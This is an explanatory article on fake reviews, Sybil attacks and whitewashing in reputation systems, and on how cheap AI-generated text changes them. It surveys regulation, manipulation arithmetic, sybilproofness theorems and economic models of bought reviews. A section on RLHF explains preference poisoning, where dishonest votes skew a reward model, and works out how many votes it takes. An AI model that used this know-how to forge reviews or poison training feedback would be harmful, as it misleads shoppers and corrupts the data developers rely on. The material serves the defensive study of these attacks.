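# Fake reviews, fake accounts and AI feedback: how reputation systems hold up when text is cheap

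## How online ratings and AI feedback votes work, and how they are faked

A reputation system collects reports about a seller, product, user or model and turns them into a score that others rely on. The star average on a shopping site is a familiar example. AI chatbot companies do something similar when they ask people which of two answers is better and use the replies to train or rank their models. Both systems depend on reports from strangers, and in both, one person can pose as many people and file many reports.

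### From a report to a purchase

Someone who buys from a stranger online pays first and learns the quality afterwards. Suppose a pair of headphones costs $20, and the buyer would value a working pair at $30 and a broken pair at nothing. An honest sale leaves the buyer $10 better off and a dishonest one leaves them $20 worse off, so buying makes sense only if the buyer thinks more than two-thirds of sellers are honest. Below that point, buyers stop buying even from honest sellers, who have no way to prove they are honest.

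Suppose buyers can now leave reports for later buyers to see. A working pair costs the seller $8 to supply and junk costs almost nothing, so cheating brings in an extra $8 today. An honest sale earns the seller $12, so cheating no longer pays if a bad report drives away even one such sale. But cheating still pays if the seller can bury the bad report for less than $8 and keep the customers. In this very simplified model, how honest sellers are depends partly on how much it costs to fake a reputation.

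The platform first decides who can post a review. Some sites accept anyone, while others invite only confirmed buyers. People then decide whether to write one and how candid to be. Until 2008, an eBay seller could respond to a buyer's negative rating by giving the buyer one, which gave unhappy buyers a reason to keep quiet. Finally, the platform condenses the reviews into overall ratings, review counts, rankings and summaries. The CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority on a new legal ban, groups these together as "consumer review information" because shoppers use them to compare options quickly.

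The text of a review may persuade the people who read it, but only the star rating affects the average. In answers to common questions, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warn businesses that consumers might see only the star rating and never look at the individual reviews. Under the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), a star rating counts as a review even if it has no text.

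### The main forms of manipulation

Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes black markets for reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook, where businesses offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialised websites also act as intermediaries, coordinating individuals or bots to post reviews.

Some of these schemes use real customers. The seller asks people to buy the item with their own money and refunds them once they post a positive review, a practice the CMA lists among its examples of illegal conduct. These reviews are hard for a platform to catch because the customer and the sale are real. They also get the "verified purchase" mark on sites that use it, since the mark only means that the platform has a record of the reviewer buying the item.

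A business can also try to lower a competitor's rating by posting bad reviews or paying someone else to post them. Sellers can manipulate ratings without fake reviews, by attaching the genuine reviews of a good product to the listing of a different one or by discouraging unhappy customers from posting.

Two further techniques exploit the weak link between accounts and people. In a Sybil attack, someone gains undue influence over a system by controlling many accounts that the system counts as separate people. (The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman with multiple personalities.) The attack uses synthetic accounts, each of which appears to belong to a separate person but is run by software or by someone who controls many others. A system is more exposed if accounts are easy to get, if it accepts reports from accounts that nobody vouches for, and if it gives every account the same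 weight. In whitewashing, a seller or reviewer with a bad record abandons the account and starts again under a new name, which avoids the punishment that was supposed to keep them honest.

### Fake reviews and generated reviews

A fake review does not reflect a real experience of the product or service and is meant to mislead, whether a person or a program wrote it. A generated review is one whose text a language model wrote. People often confuse the two, but a review can be one without being the other. For example, a refunded customer who types out praise for a leaking kettle has written a fake review, while a satisfied customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up their English has posted an honest generated one.

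Platforms have disagreed about whether customers may use AI to help write reviews of genuine experiences. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, from late 2024, Amazon and Trustpilot said they would allow such reviews, while Yelp required reviewers to write their own text. The article also reported that The Transparency Company, which makes software to detect fake reviews, had examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. The company judged nearly 14% of them, or about 10 million, likely fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million were partly or wholly AI-generated. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes. These are one company's classifications, and a cautious threshold for "AI-generated" would miss some reviews, but the figures suggest that people were still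 writing many fakes by hand.

The definition of "fake" is also unclear at the margins. The CMA defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". This does not require a purchase, so someone who received the item as a gift can review it, as can a guest who left a hotel early because they felt unsafe. The FTC asks whether a review materially misrepresents that the reviewer exists, that they used the product, or what happened when they did. The two regulators differ on insincere opinions. The CMA's examples of fake reviews include stating that a product met expectations when it did not. FTC staff read the American rule as covering false accounts of an experience but not false opinions, so it would not cover a reviewer who claims to like something they dislike.

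Paid reviews from real users are also hard to classify. The British consumer organisation Which? calls them "misleading" and reserves "fake" for reviews by people with no first-hand experience. A count of fake reviews can therefore vary a good deal depending on whether it includes reviews from customers who were refunded in exchange for writing them.

### How many fake reviews it takes

A product with 40 honest reviews that average 4.0 stars has 160 stars in total. To raise the average to 4.5, a seller needs 40 extra five-star reviews, which brings the total to 360 stars over 80 reviews. In general, a product with *n* reviews averaging *a* needs *n*(*t* − *a*)/(5 − *t*) extra five-star reviews to reach a target *t*. The number needed is proportional to the number of honest reviews and rises steeply as the target nears five.

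| Honest reviews, averaging 4.0 | Five-star reviews needed to reach 4.5 | Five-star reviews needed to reach 4.7 | One-star reviews needed to fall to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 94 | 8 |
| 400 | 400 | 934 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 9,334 | 800 |

As the last column shows, pulling a 4.0 product down by half a star takes a fifth as many fake reviews as pushing it up by the same amount, because a one-star review is three stars below the average and a five-star review is only one above it. Highly rated sellers are therefore easy to damage, and new sellers with few reviews are the easiest.

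The calculation is more complicated on real platforms. A site that rounds ratings to the nearest half star will show 4.5 once the true average reaches 4.25, which takes the seller only 14 extra reviews. If a site gives more weight to verified purchases or long-standing accounts, each review from a new account has less effect. If moderators remove half of the fakes, the seller has to submit 80 to keep 40.

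### What an attacker has to supply

Whoever wants those 40 reviews needs more than 40 paragraphs of praise. The inputs are roughly these:

- Text, unless the site accepts bare star ratings.
- Accounts that look like separate people. Their prices differ widely with the checks a platform imposes.
- Proof of purchase, where the site demands or rewards it. Under a refund scheme this costs at least the price of the product, less whatever the seller gets back from the sale.
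- Time. The CMA advises platforms to look for bursts of extreme reviews over a short period, and for networks of reviewers who all review the same businesses. An attacker who wants to avoid both has to go slowly.
- Risk of removal, which can cost the attacker the accounts as well as the reviews. There may be legal penalties on top: when the FTC issued its rule, the maximum was $51,744 per violation, though courts can impose much less.

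Language models directly lower the cost of the first item. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for its models. In March 2023 its main low-cost model cost $0.002 per thousand tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill by. A hundred-word review with a short prompt takes perhaps 250 tokens, so the text for all 40 reviews cost about two cents. By July 2024 a newer small model could write them for less than half a cent.

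Lerman and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's price cuts and model releases changed what people post, using more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared reviews that Trustpilot had tied to a confirmed transaction or experience with unverified ones, assuming that fake reviews would mostly be unverified. In the seven days after a price cut or release, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The shift was modest and came mainly after model releases. Price cuts had little effect, which is roughly what one would expect if generating text already cost almost nothing.

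The authors interpret their results as firms using AI to attack competitors. That fits the arithmetic above, but their design cannot establish it, because they could not see which reviews a model had written or estimate how common such reviews were. They also allow that Trustpilot's filters may catch self-praise more reliably than attacks, which would leave attacks over-represented among the surviving reviews. Some of the negative reviews may also have come from real customers who found it easier to write up a complaint with a better chatbot, in which case they would be AI-generated but not fake.

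Whether language models make the other four inputs easier to obtain is an empirical question, but there is at least one plausible way they could. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn the site's "Elite" badge, a sign that readers should trust the account. If so, AI-written text was helping people build credible accounts, though it doesn't obviously help them get a purchase record.

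### How AI developers use human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore train or rank models using preference data, which are records of which AI answer people preferred or whether they liked an answer.

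Much AI feedback comes from paid comparisons, in which a contractor reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Ordinary users supply more by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's reply. On public voting sites, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site uses the votes to rank the models on a voting leaderboard.

The classic way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give answers that people are recorded as preferring. Developers first train a separate reward model to give each answer a numerical score. In the usual set-up, the gap between two scores determines the predicted preference. If answers A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person would prefer A to B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean 50%, a gap of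 one point means about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes large numbers of answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but any flaws in the comparisons still affect the result.

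Preference poisoning means inserting dishonest preference data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For a single pair of answers, the calculation is similar to the one for star ratings. If 70 of 100 honest raters prefer A, 40 dishonest votes for B produce a tie and the 41st reverses the result; with 1,000 honest raters in the same proportions, it takes 401. But unlike a star average, a reward model also applies what it learns from one comparison to others. Dishonest votes on a topic with few honest votes could therefore have an outsized effect, or honest data on related topics could outweigh them, and we can't tell which from the vote counts alone.

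Votes on AI responses also differ from product reviews in who can see them. A fake review is public, so it can mislead a shopper the same day, and the attacker can check that it has not been removed. A thumbs up goes to the developer, who can discard it, weigh it against other data or leave it unused for months, and the person who clicked will probably never know. Because this feedback is private, outsiders cannot search it for suspicious patterns as they can with reviews. Public leaderboards are more like product reviews, because other people can see the scores and act on them.

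Human preference is also only one of several training signals. Developers train models on example answers, on mathematics and programming tasks that software can check, and on judgements by other AI models, all of which can dilute the effect of corrupted votes. Language models save an attacker little effort in faking thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, because a click needs no text. They matter more in paid work, where a contractor hired to give a human judgement can ask a chatbot for it instead.

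## Mathematical results on fake identities

Star averages, leaderboards and reward models usually treat each account as a separate person. Since about 2000, computer scientists and economists have studied when that is safe, mostly in models of file-sharing networks and online auctions. Their theorems apply to any system that meets the same assumptions, so this section mostly discusses those assumptions.

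### Telling strangers apart without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack*, the paper that gave the attack its name, Douceur (2002) asked whether anyone on a computer network can tell that two unfamiliar identities belong to different participants. His model favours the defender because every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography stops anyone from taking over an existing identity. It lacks only a trusted authority to vouch for one identity per participant.

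Without a trusted authority to certify identities, the only direct way for two identities to show that they are separate is to do something one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the same minute. Douceur proves that such tests have two weaknesses. First, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle must be easy enough for a cheap phone, someone with the computing power of a thousand such phones can pass as a thousand participants. Second, unless all identities take the test at the same moment, the attacker can keep passing it under new names, as often as they like.

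Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not prevent fake identities. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of three. With 10,000 honest members, that attacker can get 3,333 identities accepted.

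Keeping fakes out therefore requires that everyone has nearly the same resources, that everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and that an identity needs more vouchers than there are bad participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. He doesn't prove this, but it's hard to disagree with.

This result does not strictly apply to shopping sites and AI companies, because each acts as its own central authority. But a company can control its accounts without knowing who is behind them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each participant gets exactly one identity. Many systems instead rely on an outside authority, for example by treating each internet address as a separate user. Douceur warned that this can fail without notice if whoever assigns the addresses changes the procedure.

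### Making newcomers pay dues

A platform that can't stop people from getting new names can try to make a new name worth less than an old one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large community whose members meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and anyone can freely swap their name for a new one. Each round, newcomers replace a share α of the members.

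Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because members can punish whoever cheated in the last round. If new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Threatening to end all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats works poorly in a large group, because someone will soon cheat out of malice or by mistake. A more robust solution is to distrust newcomers. Established members cheat them some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will later be established themselves. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". In practice the dues can be milder. On eBay, a new seller may have to accept lower prices, and a new buyer may have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller posts the goods.

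The dues needed to deter cheating depend on how much a seller can gain from it. Suppose a seller can gain $50 by cheating a buyer today, then pay dues of *D* under a new name one period later. If the seller values a dollar next period at 95 cents today, cheating and starting again is worth 50 − 0.95*D*. The dues remove this gain only if *D* is at least 50/0.95, or about $52.63. If the seller can cheat ten buyers before the first complaint appears, the dues have to be ten times as large, and honest newcomers have to pay them too.

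Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement does appreciably better in their model, provided that the community is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. If full cooperation is worth 1 point per member per round, the best achievable average is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of members who leave each round. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the members leave, and 0.5% if a hundredth do. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) found something similar in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, which models file sharing. Penalising all newcomers did significant harm only when turnover was high. In the evolutionary model in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, members who judge others by reputation can defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which makes the whole community worse off.

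The proof depends on a gap between how newcomers and established members fare, which must be wide enough that nobody wants to start again under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established members. By this standard, a newcomer's discount for early customers is better than a tedious registration form, which takes the newcomer's time and benefits nobody.

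An entry fee is also a transfer, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out poor honest users. Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each person a single permanent pseudonym per community, certified by an intermediary that cannot link it to the person. This restores full cooperation in the model, and it is an early version of what people now call proof of personhood.

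Many sites require dues in the form of activity, giving an account a badge or more weight only after it has posted for a while. In the model, dues deter a cheat only through what they cost the cheat. Suppose a site trusts an account after 30 thoughtful posts that each take a person ten minutes. At $15 an hour, the dues come to $75, more than the $52.63 needed. At OpenAI's March 2023 price, a language model could write 30 review-length posts for about one and a half cents. *D* then shrinks to the cost of the account, the means of posting and the wait.

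Requiring more posts would not help much. It would take more than 100,000 of them to bring the cost of the text back up to $52.63, and honest newcomers who write their own would need years to finish. Cheap text does not weaken dues paid in money or discounted goods. A waiting period falls between required posts and these dues in effectiveness, since a cheat cannot shorten it but can wait with a hundred accounts at once.

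The model also assumes that everyone can see what each name really did. Friedman and Resnick set aside whether users report honestly on each other. That is the main question on a review site, because a seller who can write their own reports may be able to skip the dues.

### Copying the whole network

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric scoring rule is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A rule is sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by adding fake accounts. It is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who reported what about whom, so that swapping two accounts' names swaps their scores.

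The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose Ann and Ben both recommend Carl, and nobody recommends Mal. A rule that rewards recommendations puts Carl above Mal. Mal then creates four accounts, a duplicate of each person including Mal, and has the fake Ann and the fake Ben recommend the fake Carl. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give the fake Carl the same score as the real one. Mal, who started below Carl, now controls an account that ties with him. The trick works on a network of any size, however sophisticated the rule is.

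A plain star average is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it. A rule that gives extra weight to verified purchases can fall outside the theorem, but only as long as fake accounts can't get the verified-purchase mark.

The theorem shows that a successful attack exists, but not that an attacker could afford it. Copying a site with a million accounts takes a million fakes, each with a matching history. A much smaller attack may be enough against a particular rule. For example, 40 five-star reviews can lift the average of a product with few reviews from 4.0 to 4.5.

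### Scores that flow from a trusted starting point

No account in the real half recommends any account in Mal's copy. A scoring rule can use this difference if it is not symmetric. The site picks one or more accounts that it already trusts and lets trust flow outwards from them along recommendations. Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which rules of this kind are sybilproof.

In the example below, each link has a capacity, and an account's score is the most trust that can reach it from the starting point. Mal has obtained a link of capacity 2 from the starting point, then created 100 fake accounts and linked to each with a capacity of 1,000.

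| Account | Route from the starting point, with capacities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | start →(10) Ann | 10 |
| Ben | start →(10) Ann →(6) Ben | 6 |
| Mal | start →(2) Mal | 2 |
| Each of Mal's 100 fakes | start →(2) Mal →(1,000) fake | 2 |

All the trust that reaches the fakes has to cross the link from the starting point to Mal, so none of them can score more than 2. Mal can raise that limit only by winning more trust from real accounts, not by adding recommendations among the fakes.

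EigenTrust, a scoring method for file-sharing networks, uses a related idea. Each member divides its trust among the members it has had good experiences with, they pass on what they receive in the same way, and the process repeats until the scores settle. At each step, a fixed share of all trust goes back to a few pre-trusted members. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, note that this reliance means the method is not fully decentralised.

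Suppose this share is 15%, and a single pre-trusted member gives 90% of its trust to Ann and 10% to Mal. Ann passes all of hers back. If Mal does the same, Mal ends up with 4.6% of all the trust in the network. If Mal instead sets up a ring of fakes that pass trust only among themselves and Mal, Mal and the fakes together end up with 24%. EigenTrust is therefore not strictly sybilproof, but the ring's total stays at 24% whether it contains two fakes or two million. If the method instead spread the starting trust evenly over all accounts, 997 fakes added to these three accounts would receive 99.7% of the starting trust.

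The scores depend heavily on which accounts are trusted at the start. A good seller scores zero if nobody near those accounts has dealt with it, and an attacker who takes over one of them inherits its influence. People may also disagree about whom to trust. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008) proved in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* that when everyone has to agree on the scores, people one does not trust can always manipulate them, while personalised scores can avoid this. Each user could start from their own contacts, but few shoppers know anyone who has dealt with a particular seller. Social networks have more links, and later methods such as SybilRank start from trusted accounts there.

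### When every fake can collect

No fake account in the table scores higher than Mal's 2, but the 100 fakes have a combined score of 200. A high combined score may be harmless in a search ranking, where an attacker mainly wants one page near the top. It is a problem if each account can gain something separately, such as a favour, a vote or a customer to cheat.

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied this problem in networks whose members do work for each other, such as sharing files. Each member's score approximates the work they have done minus the work they have received, and members with high scores get served first. The theorem makes four assumptions:

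- Accounts with no dealings have no effect on other accounts' scores.
- Scores do not depend on names.
- A single report from a known member can raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by misreporting their own dealings.

Seuken and Parkes concluded that under any such system, an attacker can obtain work without doing any. Suppose Mal has worked for Ann, who therefore gives some weight to Mal's reports. If a real newcomer works for Mal and Mal reports it, Ann will work for the newcomer. Ann can't tell a fake account with the same report from the real newcomer, so she will work for the fake too, and Mal can then create another.

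Stannat and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, found a gap in this proof. Mal had to work for Ann before Ann would believe Mal's reports, but the proof counted that work as zero. When that work is included, the argument shows only that Mal gets some free work, which is a much weaker result than an unlimited return. Seuken and Parkes agreed, according to the Delft paper.

The return becomes unlimited again if adding a second fake does not lower the score of the first. Suppose Mal does 10 hours of work for Ann and then vouches for *m* fakes, each of which can claim 10 hours from Ann. Mal gets 10*m* hours for 10, with no limit on *m*. Stannat and colleagues prove that a system can prevent this under several conditions. The most important is that all the accounts relying directly on one member's word get no more credit between them than a single such account would. The fakes then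 have to share 10 hours. But 20 honest newcomers who have all worked for the same member would also have to share 10 hours, and the researchers accept that this makes it harder to reward cooperation.

Seuken and Parkes had by then revised their own analysis to count the attacker's earlier work. Their 2014 paper, *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, still finds that unlimited gains are unavoidable if one trusted member can introduce any number of newcomers. If a member's recommendation guarantees credit for only one newcomer, a system can prevent unlimited gains by deducting some of the member's credit each time it serves someone they recommended. Smaller gains remain possible as long as members can't benefit from misreporting. The two groups therefore disagree about one proof but largely agree on the remedy, which is to limit how much credit a member can pass on.

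The 2011 paper also describes a cruder defence. The system recomputes each score with every possible group of up to *K* accounts left out, and keeps the lowest result. This stops an attacker with *K* or fewer fake accounts from making unlimited gains. Seuken and Parkes suggest that *K* = 2 might be useful where people have one internet address at home and one at work and would find a third costly. But with *K* = 2, an honest newcomer with only two people to vouch for them would get no credit.

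### Capping each account's influence

Some loss of honest information is unavoidable. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, an algorithm for systems that predict whether a user will like an item. Each rating by someone else changes the prediction. When the user rates the item, the system can check whether that change made the prediction better or worse.

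The designer chooses the number of fakes to guard against, *n*, and the total damage to tolerate, *c*. Every account starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*. On each item, an account can do no more harm than its allowance plus the net good it has done so far. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 10, the allowance is 0.01. An account that has reduced prediction errors by 0.5 can then add at most 0.51 of error, for a net harm of 0.01. A thousand such accounts can do 10 units of damage in total. The cap of 10 holds only up to the planned number of fakes, since ten thousand could do 100 units of damage.

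The limiter also limits the influence of honest newcomers, because after a few ratings nobody can reliably tell an informed rater from someone guessing at random. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*), and that any method with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. The logarithm grows slowly, so with *c* = 10, planning for a million fakes rather than a thousand multiplies the loss by roughly 2.5. But a system that guarded against an unlimited number of fakes would have to ignore its honest raters completely.

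The guarantee has gaps. It limits net damage over all items, so a seller could gain influence by rating a hundred films accurately and then use it to promote one bad one. Predictions would be hardly any worse overall, but the seller might make a lot of money. The limiter also measures only the immediate effect of a rating, not how it might distort later predictions, which Resnick and Sami leave for future work. Finally, it needs an honest verdict from the user later on, which is often missing when the rating is a vote between two AI answers.

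*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. The protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, but the total damage still depends on how many users an attacker can pretend to be.

### Where the price of text comes in

These proofs depend on the number of identities, reports and resources, not on the wording of reviews. The theorems therefore still hold when text becomes easier to produce, but that change can affect whether their assumptions are realistic and which numbers to use in them.

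Cheng and Friedman's theorem ignores the cost of creating fake identities, so in theory language models make nothing worse, but in practice they make the attack in the proof more feasible. A convincing copy of a community needs thousands of accounts that write differently, and moderators can spot reviews copied between accounts. A language model can produce that variety for very little money.

Results that depend on costs are more exposed to cheap text. A sign-up test that asks for a paragraph of writing is a resource test in Douceur's sense, with human effort as the resource. People have roughly similar amounts of it, which made ρ small, but someone with a language model can write as much as thousands of people. Seuken and Parkes's 2014 model assumes that each fake costs at least a tiny amount, because an attacker with free fakes could live off the small favours that members do for strangers.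 Seuken and Parkes mention that fakes cost something in practice because sites set puzzles to keep out bots and because attackers need extra internet addresses, whose price is unaffected by cheap text.

Text could also help the defender. If the wording of reviews revealed which were fake, a site could treat Mal's copy differently from the original, which would break the symmetry that the proof depends on. But we can't determine mathematically whether wording does reveal fakes.

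## Economic models of bought reputation

The theorems about fake identities show what an attacker could do to a score, but not whether the attack is worth its price or how buyers respond once they know it happens. Economists model sellers and buyers together. In these models, sellers buy fake reviews as long as the next one brings in more than it costs, and buyers estimate how common fake reviews are. Economists then look for an equilibrium, where nobody would gain by behaving differently.

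### Ratings that everyone inflates

In *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, Dellarocas (2006) modelled firms that pay to post anonymous praise of their own products. Buyers in the model know that firms do this and mark the ratings down accordingly.

A simplified example shows why firms would buy fake reviews. A good firm has an honest rating of 4.0 and a poor firm has 3.0. For either firm, each extra star in buyers' estimate of it adds $100 in profit. Adding *m* stars with fake reviews costs *c* × *m*² dollars. One star therefore costs *c*, and two stars cost four times as much. A firm keeps buying until the next small increase in its rating would cost as much as it earns, which happens at *m* = 50/*c*.

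| Price of one full star (*c*) | Stars each firm adds | Good firm's displayed rating | Poor firm's displayed rating | Spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | $10 |
| $100 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | $25 |
| $50 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | $50 |

Buyers who know the size of the inflation subtract it and get back to 4.0 and 3.0, so the firms have wasted their money. But neither firm can afford to stop. If the good firm quits when *c* is $100, buyers still take half a star off its uninflated 4.0, and it loses $50 of business to save $25. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race". Cheaper fakes increase the waste. In the table, when the price of a star falls by 80%, each firm's spending rises fivefold.

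Dellarocas suggests filters that make manipulation more expensive, which would move the firms back up the table. He also finds that as honest reviews accumulate, firms have more to gain from such filters than consumers do. Language models make manipulation less expensive, but perhaps not by much on Amazon, where most of the cost was refunding the product, according to *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021).

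### Which firms buy more

Both firms in the table add the same amount because both gain the same from a star. If a star is instead worth $200 to the good firm, perhaps because it is near the top of the search results, then with *c* at $250 that firm adds 0.4 stars while the poor firm adds 0.2, and the gap between their ratings widens from 1.0 to 1.2. Averages based on a few honest reviews are noisy, so a wider gap is easier to see, and the fake reviews make the ratings more informative. If a star is worth $200 to the poor firm instead, the gap shrinks to 0.8 and the ratings become less informative.

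Dellarocas's general condition is that fakes add information if a firm's profit, after the cost of manipulation, is "supermodular" in quality and manipulation, meaning that extra manipulation is worth more to a better firm. If it is worth more to a worse firm (the "submodular" case), fakes remove information. He and colleagues explain that the supermodular case arises if demand rises convexly with the rating, so that going from 4.5 to 4.6 stars wins more customers than going from 3.5 to 3.6. They consider this plausible because ratings affect a product's place in search results.

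However, the way star ratings are averaged weakens the helpful case. A product with 40 honest reviews needs 40 five-star fakes to go from 4.0 to 4.5, but only 14 to go from 3.0 to 3.5. If each fake costs the same, the lower-rated firm pays about a third as much for the same half-star rise.

The five-star ceiling can even hide the difference between the firms. Suppose *c* falls to $10 and buyers assume that any firm below five stars is the poor one. The good firm pays $10 to reach 5.0 and the poor firm pays $40. Buyers know that both firms have paid for their ratings but can't tell them apart, so they treat each as a 3.5. The poor firm gains half a star, worth $50, for $40. The good firm loses $50 on top of the $10 it paid, but it would lose another $50 if it stopped paying.

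### Buyers who take ratings at face value

Some buyers believe the displayed rating without discounting it. If half of all buyers do this, the firms in the table still make the same choices, because an extra star still raises every buyer's opinion by one star. But the naive buyers can lose money. Suppose a product is worth $10 per true star to a buyer, and the poor firm charges $33 for something worth $30. When a full star costs $250 to fake, a naive buyer sees 3.2 stars, values the product at $32 and doesn't buy it. When a star costs $100, the same buyer sees 3.5 stars, pays $33 and loses $3. An aware buyer subtracts the fake half star, values the product at $30 and doesn't buy it.

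When both firms inflate their ratings equally, the better firm still ranks first. If the good firm refuses to cheat, the order can reverse. At *c* = $40, the poor firm displays 4.25 and the good firm displays its honest 4.0, so naive buyers think the poor firm is better.

Fake reviews also affect customers through prices. In the two-product model in *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024), the firm that buys reviews raises its price, which hurts even customers who would have chosen it anyway. The honest firm cuts its price to win back sales, which benefits its remaining customers. General mistrust of ratings can also lower prices, since a good product that can't stand out through its reviews has to compete on price.

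### Why a good fake isn't always a rave

In Dellarocas's model, firms choose how much to inflate an average. Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2021), in *Fake Reviews*, asked instead what a single fake review should say when the buyer knows that some reviews are fake but not which ones. An honest reviewer reports their experience as a score, and a fake reviewer picks the score that would most improve the buyer's opinion.

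If every fake review gave the top score, buyers would learn to ignore top scores. So fake reviewers spread their ratings over a range of good scores, with more near the top, until every score in the range is equally persuasive. In the paper's main example, a quarter of reviews are fake and the buyer starts out 50% sure that the product is good. Scores run from 0 to 100, and if all reviews were honest, a score of 90 would leave the buyer 90% sure. With the fakes, any score above 67 leaves the buyer only 67% sure, even if it is an honest 100.

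The ceiling falls as fakes become more common. By the same formula, it would be about 76% if a tenth of reviews were fake and 59% if half were. Fakes also make honest reviews of good products less convincing. In the main example, one review of a good product raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to 59% on average, compared with 67% without fakes. Fakes slow learning but don't stop it, because each further review still moves buyers towards the truth on average.

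Glazer and colleagues also proved that a platform in their model can't help buyers by deleting or merging reviews based on their content. If a site removed every score above 90, it would lose the honest reviews with those scores, and fake reviewers would switch to whichever remaining scores persuaded buyers most. The platform in the model knows only what each review says, so the proof doesn't cover a site that also looks at purchase records or at which accounts act together.

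Coarse feedback gives fake reviewers no way to disguise themselves and no need to be subtle. Glazer and colleagues note that if people can only click "like" or not, the fake reviewer always clicks "like".

The model takes the share of fakes as given and assumes that buyers know it. It therefore can't predict how many more fakes sellers would buy if the price fell, or what would happen if buyers were slow to notice the increase.

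### Warning buyers helps some and hurts others

Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, added naive buyers, who believe every review. In the model, fake reviewers face a trade-off, because extreme praise works best on naive buyers but moderate praise is more credible to aware ones. The more naive buyers there are, the more extreme fake reviews become.

The size of the effect depends on the numbers. If half of all reviews are fake and product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, Knapp's formula gives these results:

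| Share of buyers who are naive | Lowest score a fake will give | Chance that a fake leads to a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 88 | 88% |
| 50% | 76 | 76% |
| 25% | 66 | 66% |
| Almost none | 59 | 59% |

A campaign that cuts the naive share from 50% to 25% helps the people who become aware to make better choices. Those who stay naive also gain, because fakes become less exaggerated. But buyers who were already aware are worse off, because they can now be sure a score is genuine only if it is below 66, whereas before the campaign they could be sure of any score below 76. Knapp proved that the total effect on buyers is positive when nearly everyone is naive or nearly everyone is aware, and numerical tests suggested that it is usually positive in between.

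This result depends on buyers not knowing who is biased. Knapp contrasts it with a 2007 model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in which everyone providing information is biased and aware listeners know exactly how to correct for it. In that model, warning people leads to more exaggeration, which hurts those who stay naive and doesn't affect those already aware. A review site looks more like Knapp's model because it mixes customers and impostors. A page of testimonials on a seller's own website may be closer to the 2007 model.

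Honest reviewers may also understate the quality of excellent products. In Knapp's model, they do this if they want to help buyers as much as possible, because a very high score looks fake. Someone who thinks a product deserves 95 would give it the lowest score that fake reviews give. In Glazer and colleagues' model, by contrast, buyers do best when honest reviewers tell the truth, because there are no naive buyers to attract extreme fake reviews.

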